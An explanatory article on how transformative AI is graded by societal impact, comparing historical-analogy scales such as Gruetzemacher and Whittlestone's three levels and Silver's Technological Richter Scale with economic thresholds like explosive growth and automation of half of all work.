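# Graded levels of transformative AI: how scales of societal impact are defined, measured and used

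## What it means to grade AI by its effect on society

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that could cause major, lasting change in society. Researchers and grantmakers adopted the term in the second half of the 2010s, but they have never agreed on how large the change has to be. A graded scale replaces a single threshold with ordered levels, ranging from a change in one sector, such as warfare or education, to a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. An impact scale grades AI by how much it changes or could change society, while a capability scale grades AI systems by what they can do, regardless of how society uses them. People who build such scales disagree about whether to separate the levels by likeness to past technologies, economic change, the abilities of the systems, or the safeguards and policies that each level should trigger.

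### Why people wanted a term based on effects

Most older definitions of advanced AI compare a machine with a person. Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, and a superintelligence greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain. None of these definitions covers how such a machine would affect society.

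Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, started from AI's effects on society. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which weighs a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a machine has consciousness or emotions. An AI system that analysed the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking most other human abilities. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) likewise favours the term "transformative AI" because it carries no broad assumptions about what an advanced system must be like. The idea is older than the term. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Herbert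 Simon wrote in 1965 about machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, and discussed them in purely economic terms.

### Four definitions of one term

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four early definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's short definition covers AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition, which any of three developments would satisfy:

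- AI systems become able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems become able to do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

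The jobs test measures ability, so a system could pass it before any employer had bought the system. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set a lower bar, defining transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe explained in a footnote that writers had used "transformative" for everything from mundane reorganisation of industries to changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that he had deliberately chosen a meaning between the two. The broader sense would let researchers join discussions of AI that are mostly about smaller changes. It would also keep them alert to modest beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would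 not have looked revolutionary to most people. Dafoe acknowledged that a broad term may draw attention away from the largest effects.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) places transformative AI on a continuum of ability between AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and superintelligence. Transformative AI can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". A general-purpose chatbot fits that description whether or not it changes anything. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the article, which argues that a technology's impact often depends at least as much on how organisations adopt it as on its raw characteristics. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used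 the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

The last of the four comes from Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the Center for the Governance of AI conducted in June 2018. It covers systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Dafoe had thus published two definitions within about half a year, one requiring less impact than the Industrial Revolution and the other a comparable impact.

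Three imagined cases show how far apart the definitions are.

| Case | Karnofsky | Dafoe | Horowitz | Zhang and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI permanently changes warfare and little else | Probably not transformative | Transformative, as a radical change in power | Depends only on the system's abilities | Probably not transformative |
| AI matters as much as electricity did | Not transformative | Transformative | Depends only on the system's abilities | Not transformative |
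| A system could do most jobs, but nobody deploys it | Fails the short definition, meets the longer one | Transformative | Transformative, unless superintelligent | Transformative, if its effects could be that large |

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it, perhaps partly because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that typically denotes a much smaller change. The White House added to the confusion in 2018 when it wrote that AI "is quickly transforming American life and American business" (quoted in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone). Two years earlier, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. The two statements are consistent only because they use the same word for changes of quite different sizes. Gruetzemacher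 and Whittlestone responded by splitting the term into three levels.

### Five choices behind any scale

More levels help only if their author settles five questions, and many authors leave some of the answers implicit.

A grade for societal impact could apply to a single model, a technology, or the state of the world at a given date. The Industrial Revolution wasn't the result of one particular steam engine, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever produced change on that scale. Such change seems to have come from clusters of technologies, possibly together with other social factors. AI is hard to classify because it is less a single technology than a method that yields many, from language processing to robotics. A regulator deciding on one model would learn little about it from a grade for the whole cluster.

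A scale can grade AI by its potential effect on society or only by what has actually happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade potential, because nobody can say for certain in advance what a given type of system will bring about. However, potential that is never realized is hard to distinguish, from the outside, from potential that never existed. In their own example, AI surveillance appears able to change irreversibly how authoritarian governments suppress dissent, but whether it does so depends more on politics than on engineering. Muehlhauser suggests a position between the two, in which the effect is more or less locked in by a certain date even though most of it has yet to arrive.

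The same AI system can rank differently depending on which criterion separates the levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone begin with practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They then distinguish breadth (how many parts of life a change touches) from extremity (how large the change is). Other authors use economic output, the range of tasks that machines can perform, or the severity of possible harm. A system whose main effect was to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, would rank high for harm but might rank low for economic output.

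A level also needs an anchor and an indicator. The anchor is a known example that fixes the level's meaning, such as electricity. The indicator is a measurable quantity that shows whether the world has reached the level, such as productivity growth. With only an anchor, readers are left to argue about whether AI's effects resemble it. The anchor is still needed to explain why a given value of the indicator matters.

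Finally, some scales only describe AI's effect on society, while others contain triggers, which oblige a company or a government to act when a level is reached. In scales with triggers, a misplaced boundary wastes money or reduces safety, as well as making the scale less clear.

### What an ordinal scale allows

Most impact scales are ordinal, meaning their levels are ranked but the steps between them need not be equal. On a three-level scale, for example, 1 might mean lasting change in one sector, 2 lasting change across most of life, and 3 change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose two panels of three forecasters estimate which level AI will have reached by 2040. Everyone on panel A answers 2, while the members of panel B answer 1, 1 and 3. Panel A's average is 2 and panel B's is about 1.7, so panel A seems to expect more change.

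But the numbers are only labels. Renumbering the same three levels as 1, 2 and 10 keeps their order and leaves panel A's average at 2, but panel B's average becomes 4. Panel B now seems to expect more, although no forecaster has changed their mind. The differences between levels also depend on the numbering. The step from the middle level to the top is equal to the step below it on the first numbering, but eight times as large on the second.

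Renumbering the levels doesn't change the medians, since panel A's median answer is the middle level and panel B's is the lowest whichever labels are used. Comparing averages requires a further assumption about spacing, for example that each step multiplies the effect by ten, or that each level corresponds to a measured rate of economic growth. The levels can then be renumbered only by replacing each number *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is greater than zero, because this keeps the relative sizes of the steps.

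Even a bare ranking assumes that any two cases can be put in order. Breadth and extremity are separate dimensions, and it is not obvious whether an extreme change in warfare should rank above a mild change in everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that the two may not increase together, and for practical reasons they use only examples where both do.

### General purpose technologies and the productivity delay

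The middle of an impact scale is usually defined using the concept of a general purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, following the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, define this as a technology that initially has much scope for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many uses and many spillover effects on people and industries beyond those that adopt it. Steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and computers qualify, but nuclear weapons generally do not, despite their effects on war and diplomacy. Because wide use and spillover effects can take time to appear, the label is much easier to apply in hindsight than at the outset.

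Grading AI by its effect on society also allows for a long delay between a technology's arrival and its effects. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity is the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labour and other inputs. It tends to rise noticeably only after a technology has gone through much of its early improvement and people have made many complementary innovations. For example, early adopters of electricity often replaced a factory's steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their plants around many small motors. Accounting adds to the delay, because firms spend heavily at first on retraining and reorganisation, much of which national statistics do not record as output.

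Because a technology can take years to raise productivity, two people can agree on every fact about it at a given time and still grade it differently. Someone grading by potential might rank it with electricity, while someone grading by productivity figures might find little effect so far. No one can tell from the early figures who will turn out to be right, because a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same in its early years.

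### Why two revolutions mark the upper end

Karnofsky arrived at the upper benchmark by asking which historical developments were the most significant and whether AI could compare with them. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, and the Industrial Revolution brought mechanised production and growth that has continued since. Karnofsky regards both as fundamental and permanent changes in the nature of civilisation. New technologies and ideas, the products of human intelligence, seem to have driven both, so a technology that supplies intelligence might plausibly drive a third. Two such changes have occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, so it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented.

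Historical data support singling out the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and found that the changes after the Industrial Revolution were far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" of electricity and computing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world economic output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both turned sharply upward in the same period.

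Still, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only two cases, and the first mostly predates written records, so only the second can be usefully charted. "Comparable" is also vague. It could refer to the final size of the change, its speed, or a lasting rise in the growth rate, and a future transition could match the Industrial Revolution in one respect but not the others. Dafoe expects that superintelligence would enable changes more profound than either revolution, so the top level of most scales has no upper limit.

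### What forecasters and governments want from a scale

A forecaster wants a question that somebody can settle afterwards, with a level, a date and an agreed way to tell whether the world has reached that level. The forecast is still worth scoring if the verdict comes years late. Karnofsky wrote the longer definition partly so that people could later judge whether transformative AI had arrived.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, lists the usual requirements for a legal definition: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Ideally, a regulator could also tell before a model's release whether the definition applies to it. Terms based on social effects are poorly suited to this, because regulators may be able to apply them only after the models have spread through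 the economy. A technical measure is easier to check early, but it can go out of date quickly. In the 1990s, American export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade.

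## Levels defined by comparison with past technologies

A comparison with electricity doesn't go out of date the way a limit on computing speed does, and people often make it. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and AI in military affairs, reports that a Google search for the exact phrase "AI is the new electricity" returned about 37,000 hits in January 2020. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng had popularised the phrase in a speech at Stanford three years earlier.

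Comparing AI with past technologies does not require a theory of intelligence. We can ask whether a system has changed society as much as the internal combustion engine did without settling whether it understands language or how closely it resembles a human mind. Electricity, for example, reshaped daily life although it has no cognitive abilities. Terms such as artificial general intelligence do depend on judgments about a system's abilities. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that these terms imply that only human-level or sufficiently general systems deserve concern.

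Comparisons with past technologies can also cover effects outside the economy. According to *Engines of Power*, electricity influenced military power partly through a broad range of military uses, including communications, and partly by making industry more productive, so countries could produce more for war. Grading AI only by economic growth could miss the military uses. Nuclear weapons are a starker example, since they changed relations between the great powers but had little effect on economic output.

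An anchor also brings a historical record. Anyone who thinks AI resembles electricity can look up how long electricity took to spread and which countries gained from it, so the choice of anchor shapes what people expect. *Engines of Power* criticizes much work on military AI for treating it as a fairly narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or the aircraft carrier. A country that takes that view might look for one decisive weapon, but if electricity is the better comparison, the advantage may go to whoever uses AI across the whole economy and armed forces. Such analogies have become common enough that *AI is (not) the new* (2026) proposes a framework for diagnosing those about generative AI and culture.

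### Three levels from three criteria

In 2022, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turned these comparisons into a scale. They start with practically irreversible change, which they regard as the core of what "transformative" means. The 2019 version of their paper used nuclear weapons as an example, because warfare will never be the same now that the world knows how to make them. A more trivial example was the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Many people think its layout is poor, but so much now depends on it that it is very unlikely to change. The keyboard also shows that irreversibility isn't enough by itself, and that the change must affect an important part of society.

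Breadth and extremity then separate the levels, and a person could grade a technology with three questions:

1. Could it lead to practically irreversible change in some important part of society? If not, it is off the scale.
2. Could that change reach most of the important aspects of life and society? If not, the technology is narrowly transformative.
3. Could the change be extreme enough to alter radically the measures people use for human progress and well-being? If not, the technology is transformative. If so, it is radically transformative.

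| Level | Potential effect | Historical analogue | Possible AI route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one sector such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Large language models, offline reinforcement learning |
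| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | High-level machine intelligence, or a cluster of less general technologies |

Offline reinforcement learning trains a system to make decisions from recorded data instead of real-world trial and error. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that this technique and larger language models were plausible and relatively quick routes to the middle level, which they thought might arrive within a decade. They also left open whether the spread of existing machine learning could be enough to reach that level, if it changed most of society in ways that nobody could practically undo.

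All of the routes are guesses. A technology that looks merely transformative may turn out to be radically transformative, or the reverse.

### How the scheme changed after 2019

The 2019 version had only two levels, transformative and radically transformative. It compared the lower level, transformative, with individual general purpose technologies, including nuclear power, electricity and the internal combustion engine. Within that level it sketched finer grades, from drone swarms that change warfare to learning algorithms that change employment and decision-making across many sectors. The later paper made change in a single sector a separate level and used nuclear weapons as the historical comparison.

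The wording of the definitions also changed. In 2019, transformative AI meant AI that "leads to" irreversible change, but in the later paper it only needs the potential to do so.

The criteria changed more than the levels did. The 2019 version used generality, fundamentality and extremity. Generality became breadth, and fundamentality, meaning how far a change reaches into the basic ways people live, work and organise, no longer separates the levels. This affects how well the agricultural revolution fits as an anchor for the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had called it perhaps the most fundamental change in history, but had called the Industrial Revolution probably the most extreme, defining extremity as a very large change over a short period. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so the agricultural revolution fits awkwardly if speed still counts towards extremity, and much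 better if extremity refers only to the size of the change.

The earlier version also drew on the economist Robert Ayres, who divided the period since 1770 into five technological transformations. In the first, large-scale use of coal replaced water power, and in the second, steam power spread to textiles and railways. Together they make up the first industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treated a single one of Ayres's transformations as comparable to the lower of their two levels. The Industrial Revolution therefore reaches the higher level if a historian counts it as one event, but only the lower level if the historian counts each transformation separately. AI's grade can likewise depend on whether an observer grades language models alone or everything that AI made possible over fifty years.

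### The top level in a strategy game

Gruetzemacher has also used the top level in Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which eight players run the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they negotiate, choose public and private actions, and assign a limited supply of AI talent to projects. A technology tree determines which advances must come before others, and dice rolls determine whether a project succeeds. The game was meant to explore possible futures and to train AI developers and policy professionals.

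A later version simplified the tree into two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and the other for reinforcement learning, much like the two quick routes in the 2022 paper. The tree has four levels, and research at the fourth can produce either artificial general intelligence, which in the game is a goal-driven agent, or comprehensive AI services, a set of AI systems offered as separate services. Both count as "radically transformative AI" in the game. When a team develops one, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

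*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. More than one team often reached the top level on the final turn, and the story ended badly if any of those teams' systems proved unsafe.

In the game, "radically transformative" is the last step of a capability scale. A team reaches it by finishing the research, regardless of what has happened to society. This is sensible for a game, since players need to know when someone has reached the goal. But the games can't show whether such a system would change the world as much as farming did, because the designers assumed it would when they chose the label.

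For the same reason, the games are weak evidence about the lower levels. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that AI can be dramatically destabilising well before the top level. They may be right, but they had written harmful side effects of AI into the rules as "concerns" for players to deal with. The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the results of many actions and wrote up the lessons, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the stories. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge or in training for the field, which makes the players' choices more realistic but does not test the rules.

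### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, a statistician and writer on forecasting, proposed a longer scale, the Technological Richter Scale, in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. It ranks inventions of every kind, and its levels run from a passing thought to the end of human dominance. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes each level in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024).

| Level | What the invention does | Silver's examples |
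|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays a half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
| 2 | Works, but never spreads | A family's own method of brining chicken |
| 3 | Enters an official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | Finds somebody who will pay for it | An invention sold commercially |
| 5 | Succeeds commercially and matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
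| 7 | Measurably affects everyday life, as one of the leading inventions of a decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | Disrupts the whole of society, as a candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Changes the course of human history beyond dispute | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

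Silver borrows two features from the scale for earthquakes. Each level stands for ten times the effect of the one below, and higher levels are rarer in proportion, so that there are about ten times as many 6s as 7s. (For earthquakes, the factor of ten describes the shaking that instruments record. The energy released rises about 32-fold with each step.)

The tenfold steps would define how far apart the levels are, which an ordinal scale does not. If an invention at level *L* has an effect proportional to 10^*L*, then an invention at 8 matters a hundred times as much as one at 6, and the video recorder, at 6.8, mattered about six times as much as the Post-it note, at 6.0 (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). Together, the two borrowed features also imply that each level contributes the same total effect, since there would be ten times as many 6s as 7s, each with a tenth of the effect. It isn't clear that Silver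 means to claim this, and it would be hard to check.

Silver gives no unit, so his levels are only ranked. A seismograph measures how far the ground moves, but Silver doesn't specify what increases tenfold from one level of his scale to the next. It could be money, lives, hours saved or something else, and an invention's place on the scale would depend on which he chose.

The claim about rarity is partly true by definition. Silver describes a 6 as a contender for technology of the year, a 7 as one of the leading inventions of its decade, and an 8 as a candidate for technology of the century. Higher levels require an invention to stand out over a longer period, so they are bound to be rarer. These definitions also mean that a technology might rank lower than another with the same effect because it appeared in a century with more major inventions.

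Forecasters use the scale anyway, including the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its main advantage is that most people already know roughly how much the car or the internet mattered. But the lower half is of little use for AI, and Mowshowitz suggests it might be worth compressing to make more room at the top.

### Three technologies on both scales

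Nuclear weapons, electricity and agriculture show how far the two scales can disagree.

| Technology | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Lowest of three levels | 9 |
| Electricity | Middle level | 8 |
| Agriculture | Top level | 9 |

Nuclear weapons rank below electricity on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale and above it on Silver's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate their lower two levels by breadth of impact, and nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy while electricity changed nearly everything. Silver concedes that nuclear weapons have had no obvious effect on daily life for people in a superpower protected by its own arsenal, though he adds that someone in Ukraine might see it differently. He still puts them at 9 because he considers expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, and nuclear weapons were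 the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this criterion can change a technology's level. Let electricity's effect be 1 unit, which puts it at level 8, so level 9 begins at 10 units. Suppose a nuclear war that destroyed humanity would have 1,000 times the effect of electricity. If the chance of such a war is 1%, the expected effect is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, which puts nuclear weapons at level 9. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected effect is 1 unit, which puts them at level 8 with electricity. Nobody knows this probability to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size is enough to move nuclear weapons by a whole level.

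Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade AI by its potential, so the reversal can't be explained just by saying that Silver counts possible effects and they count actual ones. A full nuclear war would be both broad and extreme, so nuclear weapons judged purely by potential seem to belong at the scheme's top level. They can be the anchor for narrow change only if people judge them by what they have done since 1945. The scheme thus compares what AI could do with what past technologies did. This is hard to avoid, because an anchor is useful only if people know how it turned out. But it means that a dangerous new technology may get a higher grade than nuclear weapons simply because it has no track record yet.

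Silver also mixes the two standards. He ranks agriculture and electricity by their effects in the world but invokes expected value for nuclear weapons, which he calls an odd case. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly describes the printing press by something that happened, a collapse in the cost of copying ideas, and nuclear weapons by a danger that has not come about, a "civilization-scale tail risk".

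The two scales differ less in where they place agriculture. It is the benchmark for the highest level on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, but it falls at the second-highest level on Silver's.

### Narrow but extreme change

Using only examples in which breadth and extremity rise together keeps the three levels easy to remember, but the scheme then can't separate narrow, extreme changes from mild ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own example for the lowest level is nuclear weapons, and their 2019 version described the effect of these weapons on conflict between great powers as sudden and extreme, but much less general than that of electricity. A mild but permanent change to the way schools teach would get the same grade.

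This could mislead anyone who uses the levels to decide what to worry about, because they might assume that the lowest level carries the least danger. The 2019 version warned that severe cases of merely transformative AI could lead to catastrophic or existential risks, for example by worsening the dangers of biotechnology or nuclear weapons.

One option is to report breadth and extremity separately. Nuclear weapons would score low on breadth and high on extremity, while electricity would score high on breadth and lower on extremity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recommended something similar in 2019, when they asked people who call AI transformative to be more explicit about which dimension they mean. For setting priorities, separate scores seem less misleading than a single grade, but they lack the simple ordering that makes a scale easy to use.

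### What anchors the top level

Another problem is that the three-level scheme grades technologies, but its top level is defined by comparison with periods of history. No single technology clearly produced either revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is a source of many technologies, which might together cause radical change even if none of them could do so separately.

The reply preserves the top level but makes its historical comparison harder to apply to a single AI system. If the top level refers to whole clusters of technologies, a single system is perhaps best compared with the steam engine. But steam power is a general purpose technology like electricity, which belongs at the middle level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do say that one critical technology seems at least to have started each revolution, with plant domestication starting the agricultural revolution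 and steam power the industrial one. They leave open why steam set off a larger change than electricity did. Without an answer, nobody can say which features of an AI system would place it at the top level with steam rather than the middle level with electricity. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues were somewhat less cautious and named farming and the steam engine as the general purpose technologies that correspond to the top level.

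Silver's top level, level 10, has even fewer precedents. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, Steve Newman places it above agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. He finds only one earlier event that reached it, the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, which was not an invention. Newman instead describes what level 10 would require: AI that can do practically anything people can, robots that come close to the same standard for physical work, and great advances in materials and manufacturing. This defines the level by what AI and robots can do rather than by comparison with past technologies.

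Even a good comparison with a past technology leaves out how quickly the change happens, so two technologies could be at the same level even if one gave people decades to adjust and the other only a few years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could match the effects of electricity in much less time, because it can build on existing information technology. When earlier technologies automated jobs, entrepreneurs had time to find new uses for the workers, but they might not if the change is rapid.

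### Harms that people could undo

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, so they exclude some widely discussed harms, such as algorithmic bias. An automated system may treat one group of people worse than another in hiring or lending, but people can correct the system or stop using it. If every serious harm counted, the lowest level would cover most of what AI already does, and "transformative" would lose its intended meaning.

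But the line is harder to draw than the example suggests, because a biased system can become as entrenched as the QWERTY keyboard once enough institutions have built their procedures around it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that the widespread use of learning algorithms might be transformative if nobody could practically reverse it. In that case, a bias built into those algorithms might be just as hard to remove. Even when a company fixes an error after five years, the harm may be irreversible for somebody who lost a home because of it.

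Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the tools available. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that some effects of colonialism have seemed locked in for many nations, and that radically transformative AI could erase or deepen the resulting inequalities. A change could therefore pass the entry test today and fail it later, once a more powerful technology makes it possible to undo. For decisions made now, today's knowledge and resources are the sensible standard, but the grade then needs a date.

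### Disputes over Silver's placements

Silver places blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz rejects this outright. He cites an estimate from the AI model Claude that the microwave has saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, compared with a market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrency, which he considers inflated. Taken literally, the tenfold rule would put blockchain about 0.35 of a level below the microwave (the logarithm of 4.5 divided by 2), whereas Silver puts it above. Neither figure is very reliable, and they measure different things, since the microwave figure adds up past benefits to users while the cryptocurrency figure is the price investors put on an asset. Still, blockchain's effects so far do not seem to justify such a high rating.

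A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* defends blockchain by predicting that it will have no impact until most economically important people can use it easily, and a large one after that. Such delays are common among general purpose technologies, so the argument isn't absurd, but it could be made for almost any technology that has disappointed people. The same reader says that printing existed in Asia for a thousand years with little cultural effect. That understates what printed books did for scholarship in China, but an invention's place on the scale can depend heavily on which place and period people consider. Another reader doubts that nuclear deterrence has changed the course of any conflict in the past 25 years. If it hasn't, Silver's level 9 rating for nuclear weapons depends even more on what they might still do.

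Credit cards show how hard it is to place a technology on a scale with tenfold steps. Silver puts them at the low end of the 7s, just above the video recorder. If credit cards are at 7.0 and the video recorder is at 6.85, credit cards have mattered only about 1.4 times as much. Mowshowitz thinks 7 is a reasonable rating for credit cards and 8 is plausible. Two people who chose 7 and 8 might not feel that they disagree much, but on Silver's scale one thinks credit cards mattered ten times as much as the other does.

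Mowshowitz tried to settle some placements by polling his readers on pairs of inventions. Blockchain lost heavily to inventions at level 6, the microwave lost heavily to those at level 7, and electricity easily beat both the internet and the car, although Silver places all three at level 8. A LessWrong commenter suggested a leaderboard based on Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. People find it easier to compare two inventions than to score one, so the resulting order would probably be more stable than one author's judgment. The leaderboard would not supply the missing unit, because the gap between two Elo ratings reflects how often one side wins. If nearly every voter thought electricity mattered slightly more than the car, the gap between their ratings would be very large.

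## Levels defined by economic change

Economic output has a unit of measurement, unlike rankings of inventions. Governments publish quarterly figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. Rough estimates of world output go back about 12,000 years, so one measure can cover the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution and a future with advanced AI. Using output also makes the distance between levels measurable, since a gain of 8% is four times a gain of 2%.

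A growth figure can also make a loose comparison checkable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which presents a statement by economists and AI researchers including sixteen Nobel laureates, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) gives figures for such a comparison. World economic growth took a few hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3% a year. Another tenfold rise, to 30%, would be a change of similar size, and a much faster one if it took only a few decades.

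### Half of all paid work

One way to set a threshold is by the share of work that AI takes over. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. Either one general system or thousands of narrow ones could meet this definition.

In the summer of 2018, 164 attendees of three AI conferences completed a survey about when AI systems could feasibly do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The questionnaire did not use the term "transformative AI". The median respondent thought AI could already feasibly do 21.5% of these tasks. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 50% within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

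These percentages form a simple scale, but the questions do not quite match the definition, which requires AI to replace people. Like Karnofsky's jobs test, they cover only what AI could do. They also give every distinct task equal weight, so a rare procedure that a few specialists perform counts as much as answering the telephone. Karnofsky's alternative measure, half of all wages, comes closer to measuring economically useful work.

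A level defined by a share of work also needs a starting date and a time limit. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now, so machinery and better farming methods displaced people from more than half of the work of 1800. Displacing the same share within ten years would be very different, because the change in farming took two centuries and people found other jobs along the way.

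### Growth ten times faster

Davidson's threshold is "explosive growth", meaning that gross world product, the output of the world economy, grows by more than 30% a year. The world economy doubles in roughly 23 years at its recent growth rate of about 3%, but would double in about 2.6 years at 30% (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Because the threshold applies to world output, it excludes local booms such as Guyana's in 2022, when new offshore oil helped its economy grow by more than 60%.

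Davidson takes such a high figure seriously because of a feedback loop that existed for most of history. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. AI that could replace workers in both production and research might restore it, because an economy can turn its output into more AI systems. Davidson considered many objections, including that 30% growth is far outside anything on record and that a few tasks beyond AI's abilities could hold back the rest of the economy. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

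Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a slightly lower threshold, growth of 20–30% a year, for transformative AI itself. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes a version of her definition that assumes people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. Under that version, AI could qualify even if regulation kept actual growth at 3%, whereas Davidson's threshold requires the growth to happen.

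A world economy that grew by 10% a year would double about every seven years, which has never happened, but it would still fall short of both thresholds.

### A model of three economic futures

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by the start of 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Korinek's earlier scenarios with Donghyun Suh, which NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes, compared business as usual with transformative AI arriving in 5 or 20 years. The new scenarios instead fix the date and vary the size of the change.

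The model treats the economy as a huge collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each single performance of a task is an instance, so AI may do one contract review while a lawyer does the next. Either labour or capital (which includes machines, software and computing power) performs each instance, depending on which is cheaper. Total output is

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where yᵢ is the output of instance i, ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. Any value below 1 makes tasks complements, so that doing much more of one task is of limited use without more of the others.

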